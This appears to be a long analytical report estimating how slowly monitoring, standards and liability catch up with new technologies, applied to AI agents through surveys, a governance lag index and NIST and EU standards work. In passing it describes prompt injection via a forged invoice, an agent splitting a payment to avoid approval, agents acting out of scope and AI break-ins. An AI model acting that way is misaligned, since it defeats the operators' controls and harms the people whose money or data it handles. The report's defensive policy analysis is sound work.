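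The last column applies to a technology that has passed 10% use without effective oversight, because its lag can't be zero. Without its three zeros, monitoring has lags of 3, 6, 7, 12+, 19 and 21 years. Half of those lags had ended after seven years and the next to end took 19, so the midpoint is 13. A forecaster who used the six-year median for such a technology would be including cases like the cloud, which existing breach laws covered before it had many customers.

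The monitoring lag for automated trading can be measured in two ways. Regulators got an emergency stop after eight years and a full record of orders after 21. The table uses the full record because an emergency stop alone doesn't let regulators see who did what. Using eight years instead leaves the median at six years and lowers the top of the range to 19.

The median lag of 19 years for liability is nearly meaningless. Four of the ten technologies had no lag, five are unfinished after 12 to 31 years, and only cars fall in between. The unfinished five are the computing platforms (email, web commerce, the cloud, connected devices and social media). In the other five cases, the harm was mostly an injury, damaged property or a firm's own bad trades, and courts already had rules for those. Asking which group a new technology belongs to would be more useful than quoting the median. An agent that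 pays the wrong supplier seems closer to the trading case, while one that leaks customer records looks more like web commerce.

Counted from the first major incident, the Kaplan–Meier median wait is nine years for monitoring, 18 for standards and 35 for liability. The liability figure depends entirely on cars, because every other unfinished wait is shorter than 35 years. Prinja, Gupta and Verma (2010) point out in *Censoring in Clinical Trials* that the method can't extrapolate past the period observed, because it assumes nothing about the shape of the curve. The liability curve therefore provides no estimate beyond the longest wait.

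US workplace safety offers a much larger reference class for standards. The Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the rules the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 each took between 15 months and 19 years to develop and issue. The average was seven years and nine months, and more than a quarter took over ten years, according to a Senate HELP Committee statement. Courts reviewed the agency's standards strictly, its procedures multiplied, and work on one rule drew staff away from others.

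Here too, the base rate depends on which agency is chosen. House Education and the Workforce Committee Democrats' *New GAO Report* counts 58 significant OSHA rules since 1981 and puts OSHA's average time to issue a rule at 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and twice the Department of Transportation's. That implies an average of about five years for the EPA and four for the Department of Transportation.

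These times start when an agency takes up a rule, which may be long after mass deployment, so they measure only part of the lag. They also cover only completed rules. The Senate statement mentions some rules that had already taken more than 20 years, and a rule against dust explosions that still did not exist nearly six years after safety investigators recommended it. Four to eight years is therefore a fair, though probably slightly low, estimate of how long a government standard takes to draft once an agency has decided to write one. Private bodies can be quicker if they have the leverage to impose a standard, as Visa did.

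### Cases with and without a regulator

Automated trading, drones and driverless cars each entered a field where a regulator already had authority. The other seven technologies did not, although some of them were subject to older laws. Splitting the cases this way gives the following Kaplan–Meier medians, again in years from mass deployment:

| Kind of oversight | Regulator already had authority | No such regulator |
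|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 (3 cases) | 5 (6 cases) |
| Standards | 10 (1 case) | 29 (7 cases) |
| Liability | 0 (3 cases) | Not reached (7 cases, 5 unfinished) |

For monitoring, having an existing regulator made no visible difference to the lag. The group with a regulator (left) includes the trading audit trail, at 21 years, while the group without one (right) includes aircraft and the cloud, at zero. Measured from the first major incident, the lag was slightly shorter in the regulated group, at nine years against 13, but one group has only three cases, so the difference could easily be chance.

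The gap for standards comes from a single case, so it supports no conclusion. The gap for liability is much larger and rests on more cases, but regulators probably did not cause it. Courts run negligence law, and aircraft had no liability lag even though they had no American regulator. More likely, governments tend to create regulators for things that can injure people or cost them their savings, and liability law already covered those harms.

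The quick orders that the SEC and NHTSA issued under existing powers are barely reflected in the table, because the test for effective oversight requires much more than a first order.

### The Governance Lag Index

Few people have tried to measure the lag for AI itself, and Liu leaves the task to future pilot projects. The most direct attempt is the Governance Lag Index from Failure-First, a small AI safety research project, which labels the dataset version 0.1. It covers 90 AI safety events from 2013 to early 2026, including attacks on chatbots, crashes of self-driving cars and accidents with robots. Each event has up to four dates:

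- when somebody first publicly documented the failure
- when a non-binding framework first acknowledged it
- when a legislature passed a binding law that covers it
- when an enforcement body became able to act on it

*Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026) defines the index as the sum of the three intervals between these dates. The two middle dates cancel out, so the total is the enforcement date minus the documentation date.

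Only nine of the 90 events have reached enforcement. Their median lag is 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years, and their mean is 1,825 days. The longest lag, 3,008 days, concerns racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers documented the bias in 2016, and according to the index, the power to act on it came in 2024. The shortest lag is the 65 days between a driverless Waymo car's near-miss with a school bus and a recall. Failure-First attributes that speed to an identifiable incident, heavy publicity and a regulator that already had authority over the product.

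The median of 2,032 days ignores the 81 unfinished events, so it is a minimum. How far it falls short depends on how long those 81 have been waiting. If all of them were less than 65 days old, they would drop out of the calculation before the first finished case and the median would stay at 2,032 days. If all had been waiting longer than 3,008 days, S(t) would still be 0.9 after the last finished case and there would be no median. The truth must lie between these extremes, and a proper estimate needs the age of every unfinished event. Failure-First's *Every Industry Has Done This* notes the basic problem, that the endpoint for AI has not yet arrived.

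The index is hard to compare with the base rates above. It starts when somebody documents a flaw, which can happen years before many people use the product. It ends when a regulator can act, whether or not the regulator has acted.

Failure-First's own comparison with other industries has a bigger flaw. It compares AI's 67 months with 12 to 36 months for a new type of aircraft and 36 to 84 months for a new class of drug. The aircraft figure is the time from applying for certification to receiving it, and new drugs also need approval before sale, so both figures measure regulatory delay, while the AI figure measures lag. Ranking them on one scale makes little sense, because a longer delay in approving a drug means fewer patients are exposed to it untested, while a longer lag in regulating AI means more users are exposed to an untreated flaw.

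Wedd comes closer to a fair comparison by starting from failures. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX about four and a half months after its first fatal crash. US drug law changed about seven years after the first clinical suspicions about the painkiller Vioxx, and one of the main banking rules that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers took 82 months. For AI, Wedd uses prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Researchers documented it in September 2022, and by March 2026 no country had enforced a law specifically requiring protection against it. But regulators grounded the 737 MAX under existing powers, without a new law. The closest equivalent to the grounding in the index is the Waymo recall, which was faster.

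The project's figures also change from page to page. An update that expands the dataset to 133 entries describes only one lag as fully computable, the 1,421 days for prompt injection, and its endpoint, enforcement, was still pending. Failure-First's home page gives an average lag of 3.9 years, which is the same 1,421 days. The first version gave that number for a non-binding framework and warned that its ten events were too few for statistics. Wedd calls the index a proposed metric that needs validation. The index is reasonable evidence that most documented AI failures have no specific enforcement addressing them, but the 5.6-year figure should carry very little weight in a forecast.

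### How easily the medians move

Removing one case at a time shows how much each median depends on individual technologies. The median for monitoring stays between 4.5 and 6.5 years whichever case is removed. For standards, removing aircraft, the cloud, web commerce or automated trading raises the median from 19.5 years to 29, and removing any of the other four lowers it to ten. The liability median can still be calculated after removing any unfinished case, but not after removing cars, because more than half of the remaining cases are unfinished.

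Adding a case has similar effects. If drones reached mass deployment in 2018, the earliest plausible date, they have now gone eight years without an airworthiness standard. Including them as an unfinished case puts the median for standards at 29 years.

Some of the dates are debatable, but changing them doesn't always change the medians. The monitoring median stays at six years if the breach laws for web commerce are dated to 2018 instead of 2006. The standards median depends more on how strict the test for effectiveness is. If Britain's rules for connected devices count as effective from April 2024, even without a prominent penalty, their lag becomes ten years and so does the median.

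*Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests cutting off a survival curve once fewer than five patients remain under observation. By that rule, the monitoring curve ends at six years and the standards curve at ten, just where each reaches or passes its halfway point. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* mentions a stricter limit of ten patients for small samples, which would rule out nearly everything here. An estimated half of standards are still missing after ten years, but the usual formula gives that estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 85%. That interval is probably too narrow, since *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* notes that the formula understates uncertainty in small samples.

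The true lags are probably shorter than these, because the choice of technologies favours famous cases, a bias that no formula corrects. Famous cases are easier to find and date, and many are famous because oversight arrived late. A technology that got a sensible standard early and never caused a scandal is unlikely to be listed. There is also a smaller, opposite bias. A technology that hasn't reached 10% use can enter the calculation only if its oversight is already effective, in which case its lag is zero. Driverless cars enter the monitoring and liability figures this way. Removing them raises the monitoring median by only half a year, but leaves the share with liability unfinished at exactly 50% from year 19 onwards.

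The cases also influenced one another, although the Kaplan–Meier method assumes they are independent. The cloud came under breach laws that already covered other businesses, drones and driverless cars came under the negligence law that followed the Buick case, and California legislated first on both breach notices and connected devices. The ten technologies therefore provide less information than ten independent cases would, and the later ones may have had shorter lags partly because legislators could copy earlier rules.

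## Judging how far monitoring of agents has come

Technologies that passed 10% use without effective monitoring took a median of 13 years to get it. Agents may not need that long, because by late 2026 many large companies have some of the necessary parts of a monitoring system, though very few have all of them working on most of their agents.

### What monitoring an agent requires

Suppose the invoice agent starts sending reminders to customers who have already paid. To deal with this, the company has to know the agent exists, tell its actions apart from those of staff, have a log of what it did, notice the problem in time and be able to switch the agent off. If customers lose money, somebody outside the company should also hear about it.

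Many companies don't know which agents they have. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory in a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. One reason is that departments set up AI tools on their own. EY's poll of technology executives, *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight. Another reason is that companies abandon projects without cleaning them up. About 30% of the agent pilots in the Enterprise Management Associates survey had ended or stalled indefinitely. Many of these were never cleaned up, although the agents had received logins and access to live systems.

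Staff can trace what an agent does if it has its own login. In EMA's survey, 54.5% of companies required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while 32.2% had the rule but enforced it inconsistently. It is harder for websites to recognise the agents that visit them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 leading agents and found that only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. A common specification for agent identity would help.

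Logs are patchy too. Just over 46% of EMA's respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Of the 30 products in the index, 10 showed users a detailed trace of the agent's actions, and 12 either had no usage monitoring or only warned users when they reached their limit. A company without an agent log would have to piece events together, as regulators did after the flash crash.

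Detection is slow at most companies. EMA found that 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed manual work and hours, enough time for the invoice agent to email every customer. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports a possible cause from a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. At 38% of their organisations, nobody had clear responsibility for monitoring AI. Although 85% thought it important to see when a model was making things up, only 58% could monitor for this effectively.

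More companies can stop an agent than can tell when to stop it. In a December survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). That is twice the share in EMA's survey that reported automatic containment within minutes. The two surveys covered different companies, but a gap in this direction makes sense because an off switch is useless until somebody knows there is a problem. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on the warning emails. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products, but some business platforms only let a customer stop all of its agents at once, which a manager might well hesitate to do over one suspicious invoice.

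Reporting to outsiders is the least developed part of monitoring. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, describes a survey of 3,221 executives at large employers in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership within a year, and 40% of those organisations changed their AI policy or framework in response. But these reports went to people inside the company. Breach laws require companies to notify outsiders when an agent exposes customers' personal data, but not when it deletes a database or pays the wrong supplier.

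EY's December survey comes closest to measuring several of these abilities together. Only 6% of respondents had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents, while 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues examined what developers tell the public. They used language models to help find 95 candidate systems, then applied several criteria. A system had to work with little supervision, handle loosely specified tasks, change things in its environment and make at least three tool calls in a row on its own. It also had to be prominent, meaning that it had enough search traffic, or that its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry safety groups. The product had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. This excluded narrow coding tools such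 as GitHub Copilot but not Claude Code, which can do other work through code.

Thirty systems qualified by the cutoff date of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five were agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. For each system, the researchers filled in 45 fields, including price, release date, approval rules, stop controls and safety tests. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the products. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30.

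Most of the gaps concern safety. The researchers found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 fields on safety and social impact, compared with about 8% of the other fields. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents and could document it for only three (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex). Four products had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it, which matters because an agent's tools and permissions determine much of the harm it can do.

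Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications. These platforms matter most for the spread of agents through firms, and their developers often leave customers to set up safeguards.

A developer with an empty field in the index may still have tested its agents thoroughly and shared the results only with customers. The index is also nearly a year old, and products in this market change within months. It is good evidence of how little outsiders could see at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence of what developers knew.

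### What the surveys asked

Surveys of companies that deploy agents are more recent but have their own problems. The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the largest of the main surveys, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. Pogorelec quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that probably paid for the survey. NYSSCPA's *As the Use Agentic AI Increases, Governance Frameworks Stagnate* summarises a Deloitte survey. EY (2026) released a separate US poll in September, and Neely (2026) gives its main results in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*.

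| Survey | Paid for by | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanson Bourne | Probably Avanade | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control how AI gets used | 87% |
| EY, September | EY | 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies | They cannot detect unauthorised agents in their own systems | 26% |
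| EY, December | EY, with Oxford Economics | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | They have monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% |
| Deloitte | Deloitte | 3,235 business and technology leaders | They have a mature governance model for autonomous agents | 21% |
| EMA | Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | Agents have acted outside their intended scope | 65% |

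The 87% figure is the least informative because it covers AI of every kind, from chatbots to process automation, and few managers would deny that their controls could be better. A more informative result about agents, from the same survey, is that 25% of companies that had quickly deployed or expanded AI reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.

In Deloitte's survey, 21% of companies reported mature governance of agents. That is far below the 74% that planned to deploy agents within two years, but close to the 23% that were using them at least moderately at the time. The percentages don't show how much the 21% and the 23% overlap, so nearly all of those users may have had mature governance, or hardly any. Respondents could also interpret "mature" in almost any way.

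EMA's 65% seems to combine two groups. Mascellino reports that 29% of respondents had seen measurable effects on their organisation and 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm, which adds up to 64.6%. More than half of the 65% would then be near misses, which matter but were noticed in time.

EY's September poll is more useful because it compares policy with practice. Although 98% of companies had a formal AI policy, 26% could not detect unauthorised agents. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, adds that 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its own governance process to deploy AI faster. Formal reviews of deployments seemed to work, since 92% of the companies that held them found problems.

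### How sponsors and self-assessment bias the answers

All of these sponsors sell something that would help close the gap. Cequence sells security products, and EY and Deloitte sell advice and assurance. A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything, by asking about a shortcoming that most companies will admit to and putting the largest number in the headline. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports an example from Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm. The firm found that 78% of US business leaders, including those who were fairly confident, lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days.

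Sponsors can also make the remedy look profitable. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) compares the 6% of surveyed organisations that have full controls, about 105, with all the others. Among those with full controls, 64% named savings of time or cost on tasks as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% of the rest. EconoTimes rightly points out that this is only an association. Well-run companies probably have both better controls and better results.

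Self-assessment mostly has the opposite effect, making controls look better than they are. Respondents are often responsible for the controls they rate, so they have reason to rate them favorably. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 32.7% set agents up with the minimum access required. Respondents also can't report incidents they never saw, so a company without logs may honestly report none, and its count may rise once it buys a monitoring tool.

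These biases affect different questions, so they don't cancel out. Sponsors most affect how large the need for controls appears, while self-assessment inflates the share of companies that say they already have them. The share who say they could halt an agent at once, 65%, is therefore probably too high, especially if few have tried it on a live system. Answers about a specific task, such as producing a 30-day record for one agent, deserve more trust because the respondent is more likely to know whether the company can do it.

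Sampling error is a smaller worry. If EY's 202 respondents were a random sample, its 26% figure would be within about six points of the true one. But these surveys mostly cover large companies, while most US firms are tiny. They provide almost no evidence about monitoring at tiny firms, which probably depend on whatever controls come with the product.

### The fall from 75% to 56%

Companies can make up for weak monitoring by having a person check an agent's work before it takes effect. The technology news site VentureBeat asked about this in July and August 2026. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that in July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deployed autonomous agents either let some changes reach live systems after automated tests with no human review, or were building towards this within a year. In August the figure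 was 56%.

The headline covers both current practice and plans. In August, 32% of those respondents already allowed such changes for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards allowing them. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point fall. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. If both surveys had been random samples, the fall would exceed the usual margin of error unless the July survey had fewer than about 26 such respondents.

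A change in who answered is a more serious possible explanation for the drop, but the increase in final purchasing decision-makers can't account for it. They made up 53% of respondents in August, up from 44% in July. They were more willing than other respondents to skip human review, so having more of them should have raised the August figure by about two points. Among these decision-makers, the share willing to skip review fell from 88% to 61%.

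Other differences between the samples might explain the fall in willingness to skip review. The samples were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Over the same month, reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Large organisations are unlikely to have adopted a new tool in such numbers within a few weeks, so the August sample probably contained different kinds of companies. If so, that difference could account for some or all of the fall.

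Two surveys of this kind can show that two groups of respondents differed, but not that companies in general changed their minds. Surveying the same companies twice would give much better evidence, and even a third independent survey would help to show whether July or August was the outlier. Even so, caution would be reasonable, because 61% of August respondents whose organisations test AI before release had seen an agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed.

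### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading developers began letting outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

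OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Having an assessor inside the company is an advance on the situation the AI Agent Index recorded, because the assessor can see things the company would never publish. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two have similar access, but bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Because the arrangement is voluntary, it doesn't count as effective oversight.

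The assessors also examine developers, not the firms that deploy agents. Their work can still help those firms. Nearly all the agents in the index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a flaw found in one model may affect thousands of deployments. But an assessor at Anthropic can't tell whether a retailer has given its invoice agent permission to issue refunds, or whether anyone there reads the alerts. Likewise, inspecting only Amazon's systems might well have missed the firewall fault behind Capital One's breach. Staufer and colleagues make the same point about agent-building platforms, where the vendor can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

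### Monitoring's place on the record sheet

Monitoring has reached voluntary guidance, the fourth of the seven events on the record sheet. Agents are on sale and in mass deployment, and the break-ins by AI models that came to light in the summer of 2026 can serve as the first major incident. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the assessors or the early official guidance on incidents. Wide coverage is clearly missing, whatever individual laws may require. Even if 65% of large organisations can stop an agent at once, most of them presumably built that ability by choice, and only enforced requirements count towards the last event on the sheet.

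Breach laws already cover leaks of personal data by agents, so the lag for these is zero, as it was for the cloud. For everything else agents do, monitoring is a censored case, with a minimum lag of about fourteen months in software development and about four months in firms generally.

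## Judging how far technical standards for agents have come

Most companies that can log and stop their agents designed those controls themselves, without an agreed standard to follow. As of December 2026, many developers use common protocols to connect agents to other software. Work on agent security has produced guidance and plans, but apparently no recognised standards body has finished a security specification that an auditor could test an agent against.

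### From request for comment to wide use

A standards body usually begins by asking what a standard should cover, in a request for information or a concept paper. It then publishes a draft, collects comments and often publishes a second draft before the final text. Then somebody has to write test procedures and approve laboratories or auditors to run them. Wide use comes last and generally requires a large customer, a dominant company or a government to insist on the standard.

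The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's security guidance, doesn't put its drafts to a vote. Its staff decide what to change after each round of comments. Even so, the time from first step to final text varies a lot:

| NIST document | First public step | First full draft | Final text | Years from first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021 | March 2022 | January 2023 | 1.5 |
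| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | February 2022 | August 2023 | February 2024 | 2.0 |
| Digital Identity Guidelines, fourth edition | June 2020 | December 2022 | July 2025 | 5.1 |
| Guide to zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the network) | March 2020 | Mid-2022 | June 2025 | 5.3 |

The two frameworks took less time partly because they describe goals and let each organisation decide how to reach them. The identity guidelines contain detailed requirements, and NIST had to build working examples with vendors for the zero trust guide. A testable standard for agents would be more like these two slower documents.

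At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national members vote on a draft for twelve weeks and often vote again on the final text for eight. ISO usually estimates about three years from proposal to publication. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC also consult their national members. If a standard is meant to support an EU law, the European Commission must then assess it and list it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the law only after this listing.

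The later stages can take years, as they did for connected devices. Britain published a draft security code in March 2018, and the European standards body ETSI turned the final code into a full European standard by June 2020, a little over two years later. ETSI's test procedures followed in August 2021, and Britain made a few of the requirements compulsory in April 2024, almost four years after the standard was finished.

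### NIST's work on agents

NIST issued a request for information on agent security in January 2026, with comments due by 9 March. Its topics included threats specific to agents, human supervision, secure development and incident response, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). On 17 February, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will write voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry develops, which is a more modest role than the initiative's name suggests. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence procurement and what financial supervisors expect.

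The work on identity is better documented. On 5 February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project is not aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may be. The project will therefore do little to help websites recognise visiting agents.

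The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk. The listing still described the project as planned. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offers a summary of the comments and says they will inform a draft project description. The zero trust guide took more than five years to complete after reaching the draft description stage. NIST plans to release shorter resources along the way, so companies won't have to wait that long for advice.

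Another NIST project may produce something testable sooner. IDMWORKS, an identity consultancy, reports that NIST is adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. US agencies already must apply controls from that catalogue, NIST publishes procedures for assessing them, and FedRAMP bases its cloud reviews on them. A version for agents would therefore already have assessors and at least one large customer, the US government.

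NIST can also finish a narrow document quickly. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting access tokens, about nine months after the draft. A token is a digital pass that software presents instead of a password. Agents depend heavily on tokens, but the guidelines cover tokens of every kind.

Industry groups have moved even faster. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 on 20 March, six weeks after NIST's concept paper. Six weeks is a short time to reach wide agreement, and in the same month the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents rely on was still maturing.

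The NIST centre behind the initiative has changed its name twice. NIST (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI). In its newer documents, "SI agents" means AI agents.

### Identity and permissions

On 27 October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out with three colleagues the principles that NIST had promised for identifying agents and authorising what they do. The problems behind them appear in an August post from the same series, NIST's *Back to the Future*, which describes five common practices that weaken security:

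| Practice | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an agent a person's login | Nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted | A separate identity for each agent, tied to its user |
| Using keys that last for months | Anyone who obtains the key can use it | Tokens that expire quickly and work only for their holder |
| Granting broad access | The agent may delete data it never needed | Permission for specific actions |
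| Running an agent under the user's account on a local computer | The agent can do whatever the user can | A restricted environment, or sandbox |
| Asking a person to approve every step | People get used to clicking "allow" | No standard yet, only emerging practice |

Many of the parts needed for agent standards already exist. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password, and companies can use it for their own agents now. Consumer agents are harder because a shop has no control over the agent that a customer sends. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST describes that work as early.

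Identity controls will probably produce the first testable requirements. An auditor can check whether an invoice agent has its own login, its token expires after ten minutes, and it can open the payroll system. Passing those checks would not show that the agent behaves sensibly. As one reader commented on NIST's post, each authorisation can be valid even though the agent has drifted from what somebody originally approved.

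Behaviour is much harder to test because an agent given the same task twice may do different things. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1% of runs, independently each time. A tester who runs it 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A new model or tool may change the result, so the tester would have to repeat the runs after each major update.

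### The October guidance on incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covers agents that exceed their authority. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break limits its operator set or implied.

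Because of the word "instructed", control incidents exclude cases where an attacker directs the agent. If an invoice agent follows hidden text in a forged invoice and pays a criminal, the agencies treat the payment as instructed, so a company with this problem would need other guidance. If the agent decides by itself to split a large payment in two so that neither half needs approval, that is a control incident.

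There are ten practices, grouped into five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond. Operators should limit each agent's access and network connections, state what is out of bounds, be able to stop it quickly and rehearse incidents.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves are working and secure.
- **Respond:** collect and keep evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
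- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. That assumption is sensible after the summer's break-ins, though most companies seem to make a weaker one about their invoice software.

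All ten practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The practices are not a standard in the sense used here, because two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a company has limited an agent's access to what is "necessary", and the agencies leave a scoring system for incident severity to future work.

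Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. Its practices include coordinating with those affected and giving outsiders a channel to report incidents, but they are voluntary, so victims can't insist on either.

### Protocols for connecting agents

Connection standards have spread much faster. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. For example, a company that wants agents to use its calendar writes a small program, called an MCP server, that lists the available actions and carries them out on request. Any agent that supports the protocol can then use the calendar. Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google adopted MCP within about five months, and Stein calls it the predominant standard for agent tools.

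Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to log in to it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result, without needing details of how the first one works. In June, Google transferred the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic placed MCP under the same foundation in December.

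A shared connection standard saves work immediately. Without one, connecting ten AI products to a thousand online services would take up to 10,000 separate connectors. With a common protocol, it takes only 1,010 pieces of software, one for each product and service. Developers can also build these connections without waiting for permission. Stein found that somebody had published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar by 5 December 2024, months before Anthropic or OpenAI offered a ready-made calendar tool. AI has since made servers easier to build, and the share of new ones written with its help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

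Early adopters benefit less from identity standards than from connection standards. A signed identity is of little use to an agent until websites check signatures, and websites have little reason to check until most agents sign. The parties also have to agree on who may vouch for an agent, which partly means deciding who takes the blame. Sharing a password works immediately. A broken connection is obvious on the first day, but a weak login may go unnoticed until somebody abuses it.

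MCP developed in this order. The first version had no standard way to authorise access to a remote server. In March 2025, the developers added an optional method based on OAuth. The quick revision is encouraging, but sender authentication for email took a long time to be adopted, and most of that time passed while it was optional.

### European and international standards

The EU's AI Act states general requirements and relies on standards for the technical detail. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects by April 2025, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. They missed the deadline, and the first draft standard, on quality management, reached public enquiry in October 2025. That month the two bodies agreed to let the most delayed standards skip the final vote if the enquiry went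 well. They aimed to have these standards ready by the end of 2026, about a year and a half after the original deadline. The Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Those standards will cover only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, so they would apply to an agent that screens job applicants but probably not to one that sends reminders about unpaid invoices. The Commission also requested them two years before coding agents became common products, and it asked for nothing specific to agents.

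ISO works on AI jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their 2022 vocabulary defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts on it to reach a goal, a definition so broad that it might include a thermostat. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI. Auditors can certify a company against it, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, not the security of any particular agent. Another reader, commenting on NIST's August post, mentions ISO work on "harnesses", the software that surrounds the model in an agent. If such a project began in 2026 and took ISO's usual three years, the standard would be published in 2029.

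### When a testable standard could arrive

For this estimate, a testable standard is final when NIST, ISO/IEC or a European standards body has published security requirements written for agents and a way to check whether an agent meets them. Private schemes don't count yet. The insurance start-up AIUC offers a certificate for agents, and its scheme could grow into an agreed standard, as Visa's security programme did, but it is still one company's product.

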